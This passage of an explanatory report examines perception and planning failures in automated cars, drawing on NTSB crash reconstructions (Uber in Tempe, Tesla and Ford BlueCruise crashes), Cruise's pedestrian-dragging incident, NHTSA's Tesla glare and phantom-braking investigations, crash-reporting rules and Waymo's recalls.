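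Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. Phantom objects had therefore shaped the car's response to real ones. The worry was not absurd. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with test cars driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. (The count does not show how many of these followed needless braking.)

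After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would just make the collision less severe. It was too late to prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Braking at 9 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved much less, because deceleration that builds at 5 m/s³ takes only about 8 mph off a car's speed in 1.2 seconds. The limits on braking were about as important as the delay, which gets most of the attention in accounts of this crash.

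The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in the woman's path and walking speed. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

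Those simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the scene on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. It seems likely that a fairly ordinary driver-assistance feature would have prevented this death, or at least given the woman a better chance of surviving, even though it would have reacted more than four seconds after Uber's sensors first detected her.

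### The operator in Tempe

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it, so she was looking away for almost the whole time the software was relabelling the pedestrian. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

Video from the car makes the road look darker than it was. A police officer who drove the same car along the road at night could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

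The operator had covered this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB cites decades of research, much of it from aviation and industrial control rooms, that found people are bad at monitoring automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had made monitoring harder about five months before the crash by cutting the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

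### The first highway crashes: crossing trailers

Owners of cars with Level 2 driver assistance have much the same job as Uber's operator, but they don't get three weeks of training. In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, drove under a semi-trailer that was crossing the highway. Another Tesla did the same in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Neither car braked, and both drivers died. Tesla had not designed its systems at the time to respond to traffic crossing at right angles, so even if the cars had detected the trailers correctly, they would also have needed a rule for braking in response. Neither driver intervened, and the NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on the automation among the probable causes in Williston.

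### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: stopped cars at highway speed

Cars using partial automation have also hit stationary cars, which are a more common obstacle than crossing trailers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes, eight days apart, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stopped cars at more than 70 mph. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away in either crash.

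Two functions could have slowed the car. The first was *adaptive cruise control*, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not cover a car that brakes to a halt while the system is following it.

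Ford's reason, like Uber's, was to avoid sudden braking for nothing. Radar is good at picking out moving vehicles by their speed, but it can have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a sign, an overpass or a bridge support. At highway speed the system must also do this from farther away, where its sensors are less reliable. Ford decided that the danger of false braking in fast traffic outweighed the benefit of braking for stationary vehicles. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the rule about stationary vehicles.

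The second function, automatic emergency braking, had no such speed limit. It combined camera and radar data and would brake only at the highest of six confidence levels, numbered 0 to 5. Ford told investigators that at highway speed and at night, it would not expect any current system of this type to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car.

#### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit.

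At that speed, cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda even if the sensors had identified it correctly. Correct detection could have helped only by triggering the emergency brakes. Data from one module showed that emergency braking was switched on but never activated. Nobody knows how close it came to activating, because a different module, which should have stored the detection data, recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact had cut that module's power.

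The Ford had plenty of room to stop. The road was lit, and the Honda was clearly visible for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. If the Ford had responded at 150 metres, braking at about 4 m/s² would have been enough. A driver some distance ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera tracked his eyes, and the car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The warnings had little effect because the system started one only after he had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a forward glance of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In the last five seconds he looked at the road in short glances totaling about one second, and the system rated him as attentive.

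Short glances at the road are unreliable when a driver expects it to be empty. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver who has used the system for thousands of miles without trouble also has little reason to expect a hazard.

#### Philadelphia

The second crash, which left better data, happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius were standing in the left lane of Interstate 95, apparently because the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph, and both men died.

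Two seconds before impact, the Ford's system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, probably a car that had just swerved around the two stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system reported no vehicle at all. At 0.4 seconds, it reported a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

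The camera software never registered a threat, even though an image stored one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead. NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone, which would explain its low confidence. This is a clearer case of a missed object than Tempe, where the sensors detected the woman early and the system failed only to classify her correctly and keep her tracking history.

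Even if the Ford had correctly detected the Elantra two seconds before impact, it would barely have had enough room to stop. It was then 64 metres away and would have had to brake at about 9.3 m/s², close to the maximum possible on a dry road. At the posted speed limit of 45 mph, stopping in the same distance would have required only 3.5 m/s². The line of sight along the road was about 160 metres, but the car that swerved may have hidden the Elantra for part of the approach. Because the Ford stored only two seconds of detection data, investigators could not tell when that car had moved out of the way.

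Another perception error may have contributed to the car's speed. Roadworks had reduced the limit from 55 to 45 mph, but the car's map still had the old figure. An optional version of the cruise control could read speed limit signs, and used the camera's reading when it differed from the map. It also let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit. The Ford had passed several 45 mph signs, but it did not record what limit it had detected or whether the option was on. It is therefore unknown whether the camera misread the signs, missed them or read them correctly without changing the car's speed.

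The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. Two seconds before the crash, the car's camera photographed her holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system that was supposed to catch inattention recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road, because it could not distinguish the road from an object held between her and the road.

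#### Would better braking have helped?

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the other contributing factors were related to speed.

The emergency brakes' failure was unsurprising, because when Ford built these cars, safety organisations tested emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph in the US and about 50 mph in Europe. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to brake automatically and avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must reduce the impact speed.

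Detecting a stopped car too late to avoid hitting it may still save the life of someone inside, because even late braking reduces the speed of impact. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts to brake hard 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower one. These percentages are averages over many collisions and would not apply to the Prius's driver, who was standing on the road.

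### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong label for the collision

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping. She survived with injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to work out the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the Nissan was only about one car length ahead when it hit her. The taxi's sensors registered that collision, and the taxi slowed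 very slightly a fraction of a second before it reached her. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Correct detection did not prevent the taxi's initial impact with her because too little distance remained to avoid it.

Exponent identified three software errors that led to the dragging. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the outermost lane with the woman still underneath instead of making an emergency stop.

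Pulling over is a standard safe fallback, and it makes sense after a light knock from another car because it clears the lane. Nothing in the published findings suggests that a sensor had failed or that the car carried out the manoeuvre incorrectly. The car pulled over because it had misclassified the collision, so the fallback was itself erroneous behaviour. A correct classification would probably have prevented the dragging, because the car would then have stopped on the spot.

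The scores for missed objects would also not include this error, because they have no term for a person the car has already hit. According to Fox Business, the review concluded that a human driver would have done better than the taxi. That seems plausible for the second phase, since most drivers who had just hit someone would get out and look.

Exponent worked for Cruise, whose car it was examining, and other investigators have not published an equally detailed reconstruction. Cruise's conduct after the crash is a reason to treat Exponent's reconstruction with some caution. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. At their first meetings with state and federal regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video but did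 not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it. The video Cruise showed journalists ended before its car touched her.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent's findings are unflattering to Cruise and agree with the known sequence of events.

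### What reconstructions can establish

A good crash reconstruction shows how each event led to the next, and a simulation can then test a step by changing it and checking whether the car still hits the person. This gives strong evidence that a particular kind of error can kill, and of where someone could have interrupted the sequence. But the reconstruction depends on what the car recorded. US rules require cars that have a crash recorder to store basic data such as speed and braking, but not what a driver-assistance system detected.

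Crash reconstructions are poor evidence of how often such errors happen. Investigators choose crashes that were severe or unusual, and they don't examine the trips on which the same error did no harm. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. The software may have repeatedly relabelled other pedestrians who were never in danger because they were on the pavement or had already crossed, but the recording of the last trip cannot show how many.

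Since 2021, US carmakers have had to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. NTSB told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened. NTSB counted 35 such reports from Ford between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them about fatal crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many crashes went unreported and how far people drove with the system on.

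Comparing large groups of cars avoids some of these problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, compared Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to similar cars that had only features such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. But the comparison covered models from 2013 to 2019, and an overall crash rate does not show how many crashes began with a detection error.

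## What defect investigations found about glare and phantom braking

Defect investigators decide whether a fault makes a whole group of cars unsafe, whereas crash investigators work backwards from one collision. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, investigates defects. It begins with a *preliminary evaluation* and may upgrade that to an *engineering analysis*, the last stage before it closes the case or pushes for a recall.

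In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance that was based on nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, where the cars had failed to detect what was ahead. In June it closed another investigation into Tesla's driver assistance, this one based on about 25,900 complaints and field reports, about cars that braked when nothing was in the way.

### Missed objects in glare, fog and dust

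NHTSA opened the glare investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 because of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each Tesla had Full Self-Driving (FSD) on when it entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. When NHTSA upgraded the case to EA26002 on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The investigation now covers all US Teslas equipped with FSD, estimated at about 3.2 million cars, and not only those known to have failed.

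FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system did not notice common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. (NHTSA's wording leaves it unclear whether this was true of all nine.)

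The alleged defect is the failure of what NHTSA calls the *degradation detection system*, software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Focusing on this failure rather than on the missed vehicle makes sense for a Level 2 car, where the driver is the backup. If the software doesn't detect the glare, the driver gets no warning and the car keeps driving without having detected the vehicle ahead.

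A late alert helps very little. Two seconds before impact, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) is 60 metres from the obstacle. If the alert comes then, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond has 15 metres left to brake.

Software that detects bad visibility can itself miss problems or raise false alarms. If it warns too readily, drivers will see the alert on many bright mornings when nothing is wrong and may learn to ignore it. If it waits for more certainty, the warning may come too late. A camera-only car also has to judge the quality of its images from those same images. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the warning threshold and the counts of correct and incorrect results for two versions of this software. The agency excludes conditions that the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

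### Tesla's updates and NHTSA's questions

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash happened. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. By that estimate, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

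In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update or when they had received it. It was concerned about the software both before and after the update, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a more basic remedy, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The phrase seems to mean using the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could plausibly recover detail from an image that looks washed out, but it is harder to see how it would help with thick dust, which blocks light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA asked for a technical description, test results,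 and a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability.

Several of the 24 numbered requests in the same letter concern the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether anyone tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more automation than the car has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road when the sun is low.

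Tesla had to respond by 12 August 2026 or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and had not published a reply from Tesla.

### Braking for nothing

The phantom-braking investigation, PE22002, began in February 2022 and covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that their cars slowed sharply, with nothing in the lane ahead, while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 six weeks later. It eventually received 1,182, and counted about 25,900 incidents after adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates. That is roughly one incident for every 27 cars, though some owners may have reported more than one.

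NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarises complaints in which a car typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. That ranges from gentle braking (10 mph in three seconds, or 1.5 m/s²) to close to the hardest braking possible on a dry road (20 mph in one second, or 8.9 m/s²). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

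NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 July, the same day as NHTSA's letter about glare. In closing the case, the agency did not conclude that the cars have no safety defect, and it can reopen it.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaint counts are a crude measure. NHTSA noticed that they followed publicity, such as a recall and the opening of the investigation, and owners may stop using a feature that annoys them. But the fall is large enough that the software very likely improved.

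The glare investigation, by contrast, had no consumer complaints when its engineering analysis began, according to NHTSA's list for the case. Drivers feel every hard phantom braking event, but when a car fails to detect a vehicle ahead, an attentive driver brakes and may never learn whether the car would have. The number of complaints therefore reflects how noticeable an error is and is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

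### Are phantoms harmless?

The record of PE22002 supports a limited version of this claim. If 25,900 independent events produced no collision, the true collision rate is probably below about one in 8,600 (at 95% confidence). However, the reports are not a random sample, and someone who had crashed might have filed a different kind of report. The absence of collisions is still reassuring, especially since the scale proposed by Kaul and colleagues would put a 10 to 20 mph loss of speed in its two most severe bands. Those ratings seem too alarming for a car with a driver ready to override it.

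Following distance explains much of the result. If the driver behind brakes just as hard as the car in front but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the speed the front car loses, or 7 to 13 metres. At 65 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 58 metres, but a driver half a second behind has less than 15 metres, and hard phantom braking could use up nearly all of it.

The danger therefore depends largely on whether the driver cuts the braking short by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do this, and a driver who is asleep or ill won't do it. NHTSA's count of zero collisions covers only the model years it investigated. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, says it has published footage of phantom braking causing an eight-car pile-up.

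Electrek has also linked two deaths to Teslas that stopped completely on a highway. Carmakers must file crash reports with NHTSA, but Tesla withholds most of the details from the public versions. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) matches the remaining details, such as the city, car model, month and exact time, with fatal crashes reported in local news.

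On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. A semi-truck tried to avoid it but clipped it from behind and pushed it into another semi, killing the Tesla's driver. The police could not explain why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches the crash to a filing that lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes a second crash, in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October 2025. A pickup truck hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 on a freeway just after 3 a.m., killing the Tesla's driver. The filing for that crash also lists driver assistance as engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph.

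The Florida match is convincing because the road, model and outcome agree, and the times are within minutes of each other. The Next Web's coverage and TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* add little independent support because both rely on Electrek's work.

Nobody outside Tesla can tell from the public filings why either car stopped. Phantom braking is one possible cause. Electrek says the driver may also have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. The Next Web suggests a third possibility, that FSD made a controlled stop, as it does when a driver keeps ignoring its attention warnings.

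The complaints in PE22002 are weak evidence against ordinary phantom braking as the cause, because none of the typical accounts ended in a full stop. But the drivers in those accounts were awake and pressed the accelerator, which may be why their cars didn't stop. If the cause was a controlled stop, the system's safe fallback worked as designed and left a stationary car in fast traffic at night. The cars that the Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia were also stationary in fast traffic at night.

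### Cameras alone or more sensors

Both investigations bear on Tesla's decision to drop radar, a change that began in mid-2021. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology report relaying Electrek's reporting, says Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no adequate radar existed.

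Musk has publicly argued that more sensors can make a car less safe. When radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose between them, and he considers that ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. This account comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-written, from the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026). The article also reports that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it because it added more noise than useful signal.

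Misleading radar echoes were part of Ford's reason for limiting its cruise control's response to stationary vehicles, and a car without radar can't brake for such echoes. But complaints of phantom braking surged after Tesla dropped radar in mid-2021, which suggests that removing it wasn't enough to reduce the problem. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone, though the timing doesn't prove that the change caused it. Incidents later fell to almost none even though Tesla did not restore radar, so relying on cameras alone does not make frequent phantom braking inevitable.

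The case for other sensors is stronger for missed objects. Glare, fog and dust can degrade all the forward-facing cameras at once, while radar can still detect a moving vehicle ahead. The disagreement between sensors that worries Musk can be useful here, because a strong radar echo where the cameras show an empty road is a reason to suspect the cameras. At the least, the mismatch could trigger the warning that came too late in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

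Radar would probably have helped less with a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian, so it isn't clear how many of the nine crashes it would have prevented. Lidar can detect both and works well in glare, but thick fog and dust scatter its laser pulses. Many Chinese carmakers now fit it as a backup, and 试驾备忘录 puts its cost at around a thousand yuan, low enough for cars priced at about 100,000 yuan. Cost and the lack of suitable hardware are weaker arguments for Tesla's choice now than they were in 2021.

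Better evidence may exist inside Tesla. The company has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The public knows little more than the title, which is too little to infer much from. NHTSA has also asked for related emails and test records, any comparisons of the system's performance across versions, and detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Since Tesla built cars with and without radar in the same year, such comparisons could be more informative than anything in the public debate.

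In the letter, NHTSA asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them increased the number of missed objects. Requiring more evidence before braking usually has that effect. If it did here, some of the reduction in phantom braking came with an increase in missed objects that can't be measured by counting complaints. No published evidence so far shows that Tesla made this trade.

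### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA learned of phantom braking from owners' complaints, and of the glare crashes from reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* currently requires a company to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash. For driverless systems, companies must also report crashes that required a tow and many that caused only property damage.

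These reporting rules capture missed objects better than phantom braking. In principle, they cover a car whose braking contributes to a collision between other vehicles. But nobody has to report it when a Level 2 car brakes for nothing and the car behind dents its bumper, and near-misses never have to be reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) argues that minor crashes are less likely to yield useful information and that reporting near-misses would burden companies. The agency accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, and expects the rules to capture the severe cases.

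Crash reporting also varies between companies. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. Lambert calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla has good data links and, as Lambert acknowledges, its cars probably drive more miles with assistance on than any other carmaker's, so its share of reports doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous.

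Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA's investigators can still read the full reports, so the withholding mainly affects outside researchers, journalists and the families of people who died.

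Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, which is the most serious gap for anyone trying to compare systems. NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare technologies. It says it can request mileage once it opens an investigation, as it did in its July letter to Tesla.

In a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue that this leaves the public dependent on companies' own statistics. They point out that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control six seconds before a crash to correct the car's mistake, Tesla's figure would exclude that crash. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, near-misses and sudden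 unplanned stops. A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had declined to add mileage or near-misses, but it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and may take comments on its scope then.

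## What recall reports and crash rates of driverless fleets show

The public record is better for driverless taxis than for driver assistance. Waymo owns every car in its driverless fleet and publishes how far the cars drive and how often they crash. When it decides its software has a safety defect, it must also file a recall report with NHTSA. In most of the failures in these reports, a bystander would see only that a car kept going when it should have stopped. The reports help show whether the car failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

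Waymo carries out these recalls by installing new software, often before it files the report, and the cars rarely go to a workshop. Waymo also writes the reports itself. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in the five recalls from June 2024 to June 2026 Waymo left it blank or entered "not reported". It explains the cause in the description of each defect instead, usually in a sentence or two.

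| Recall | What the car detected | What it did | What the remedy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, June 2024 | The pole, but with a low "damage score" | Drove into it while pulling over | Response to poles; road edges on the map |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | Unclear; either detection or response was at fault | Drove into them | Software, in ways Waymo did not specify |
| School buses, December 2025 | The bus | Slowed or stopped, then drove on to get out of the way | Staying put now outranks clearing the way; other, unspecified changes around school buses |
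| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but did not stop | Where and when cars may drive |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | In Phoenix, not the closure signs; in the Bay Area, possibly not the construction zone | Drove in at speed | Recognition, priorities and speed |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | The officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then might move off without permission | Response to manual traffic control |
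| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Not reliably the closure | Entered and kept driving | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |

### A pole, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explains that its perception software had given the pole a low damage score. The report does not define this score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate so that it doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag.

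The low score led to a collision only because the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Elsewhere, the same wrong score would usually have had no effect. Standard detection metrics would probably have missed the problem, since a correct box around the pole gets full credit even if the software misjudges the harm of hitting it.

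Waymo updated the software on all 672 cars and added hard road edges near poles to its map. The map change is a second safeguard because it keeps the cars away from poles even if the damage score is wrong again.

The recall for gates and chains is harder to interpret. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. It wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". NHTSA had counted seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16.

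In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how the car responded, so the report doesn't establish whether the software missed the barriers or made planning errors. Both may have happened, since a thin chain reflects few laser pulses, while a closed gate is much easier to detect but may look like part of the roadside.

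The new software reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024, more than four months before Waymo decided on a recall. Waymo says the software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

### Cars that stopped and then moved off

In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns the signals off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on too early.

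In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the failure to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Earlier software had the same feature without this problem, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the new predictions caused the error.

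The error came from a change in prediction, which altered when the feature that made the car move took effect. That feature had worked acceptably for some time. A test of object detection would not have exposed the error, because the car had reacted to the bus.

Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, about a week after it had rolled the release out widely. It knows of 12 related traffic citations up to 14 November and no collisions. It also points out that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Human drivers who pass a stopped bus, by contrast, have often failed to notice it. But stop arms exist because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where neither drivers nor sensors have a clear view. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens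 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete.

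A majority of incidents could fall after the fix even if each car was passing school buses much less often. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA kept its earlier investigation open for almost a year after the fix, while the fleet grew. But the fix did not end the behaviour. The main change was that cars no longer prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped, which wouldn't help a car that missed the stop arm or drove around the bus for some other reason. The updated release also included other improvements to how cars behave around school buses, but Waymo's report does not describe them.

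Outsiders can't calculate the rate of Waymo school bus incidents before and after the software fix because NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police or a school district can issue a citation only if a person or camera records the car.

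Waymo recalled cars for a similar failure in November 2026. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, explains that the cars may stop for a police officer's hand signal but fail to stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

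This suggests that the software dropped the order to stop once it could no longer detect the officer. It makes sense for a tracker to drop an object it hasn't detected for a few seconds, but an instruction should still apply after the person who gave it is out of view. Some commercial sign readers already handle stop signs this way, keeping them in force after they leave view. Waymo completed its software update for hand signals on 6 November.

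### Water and smoke

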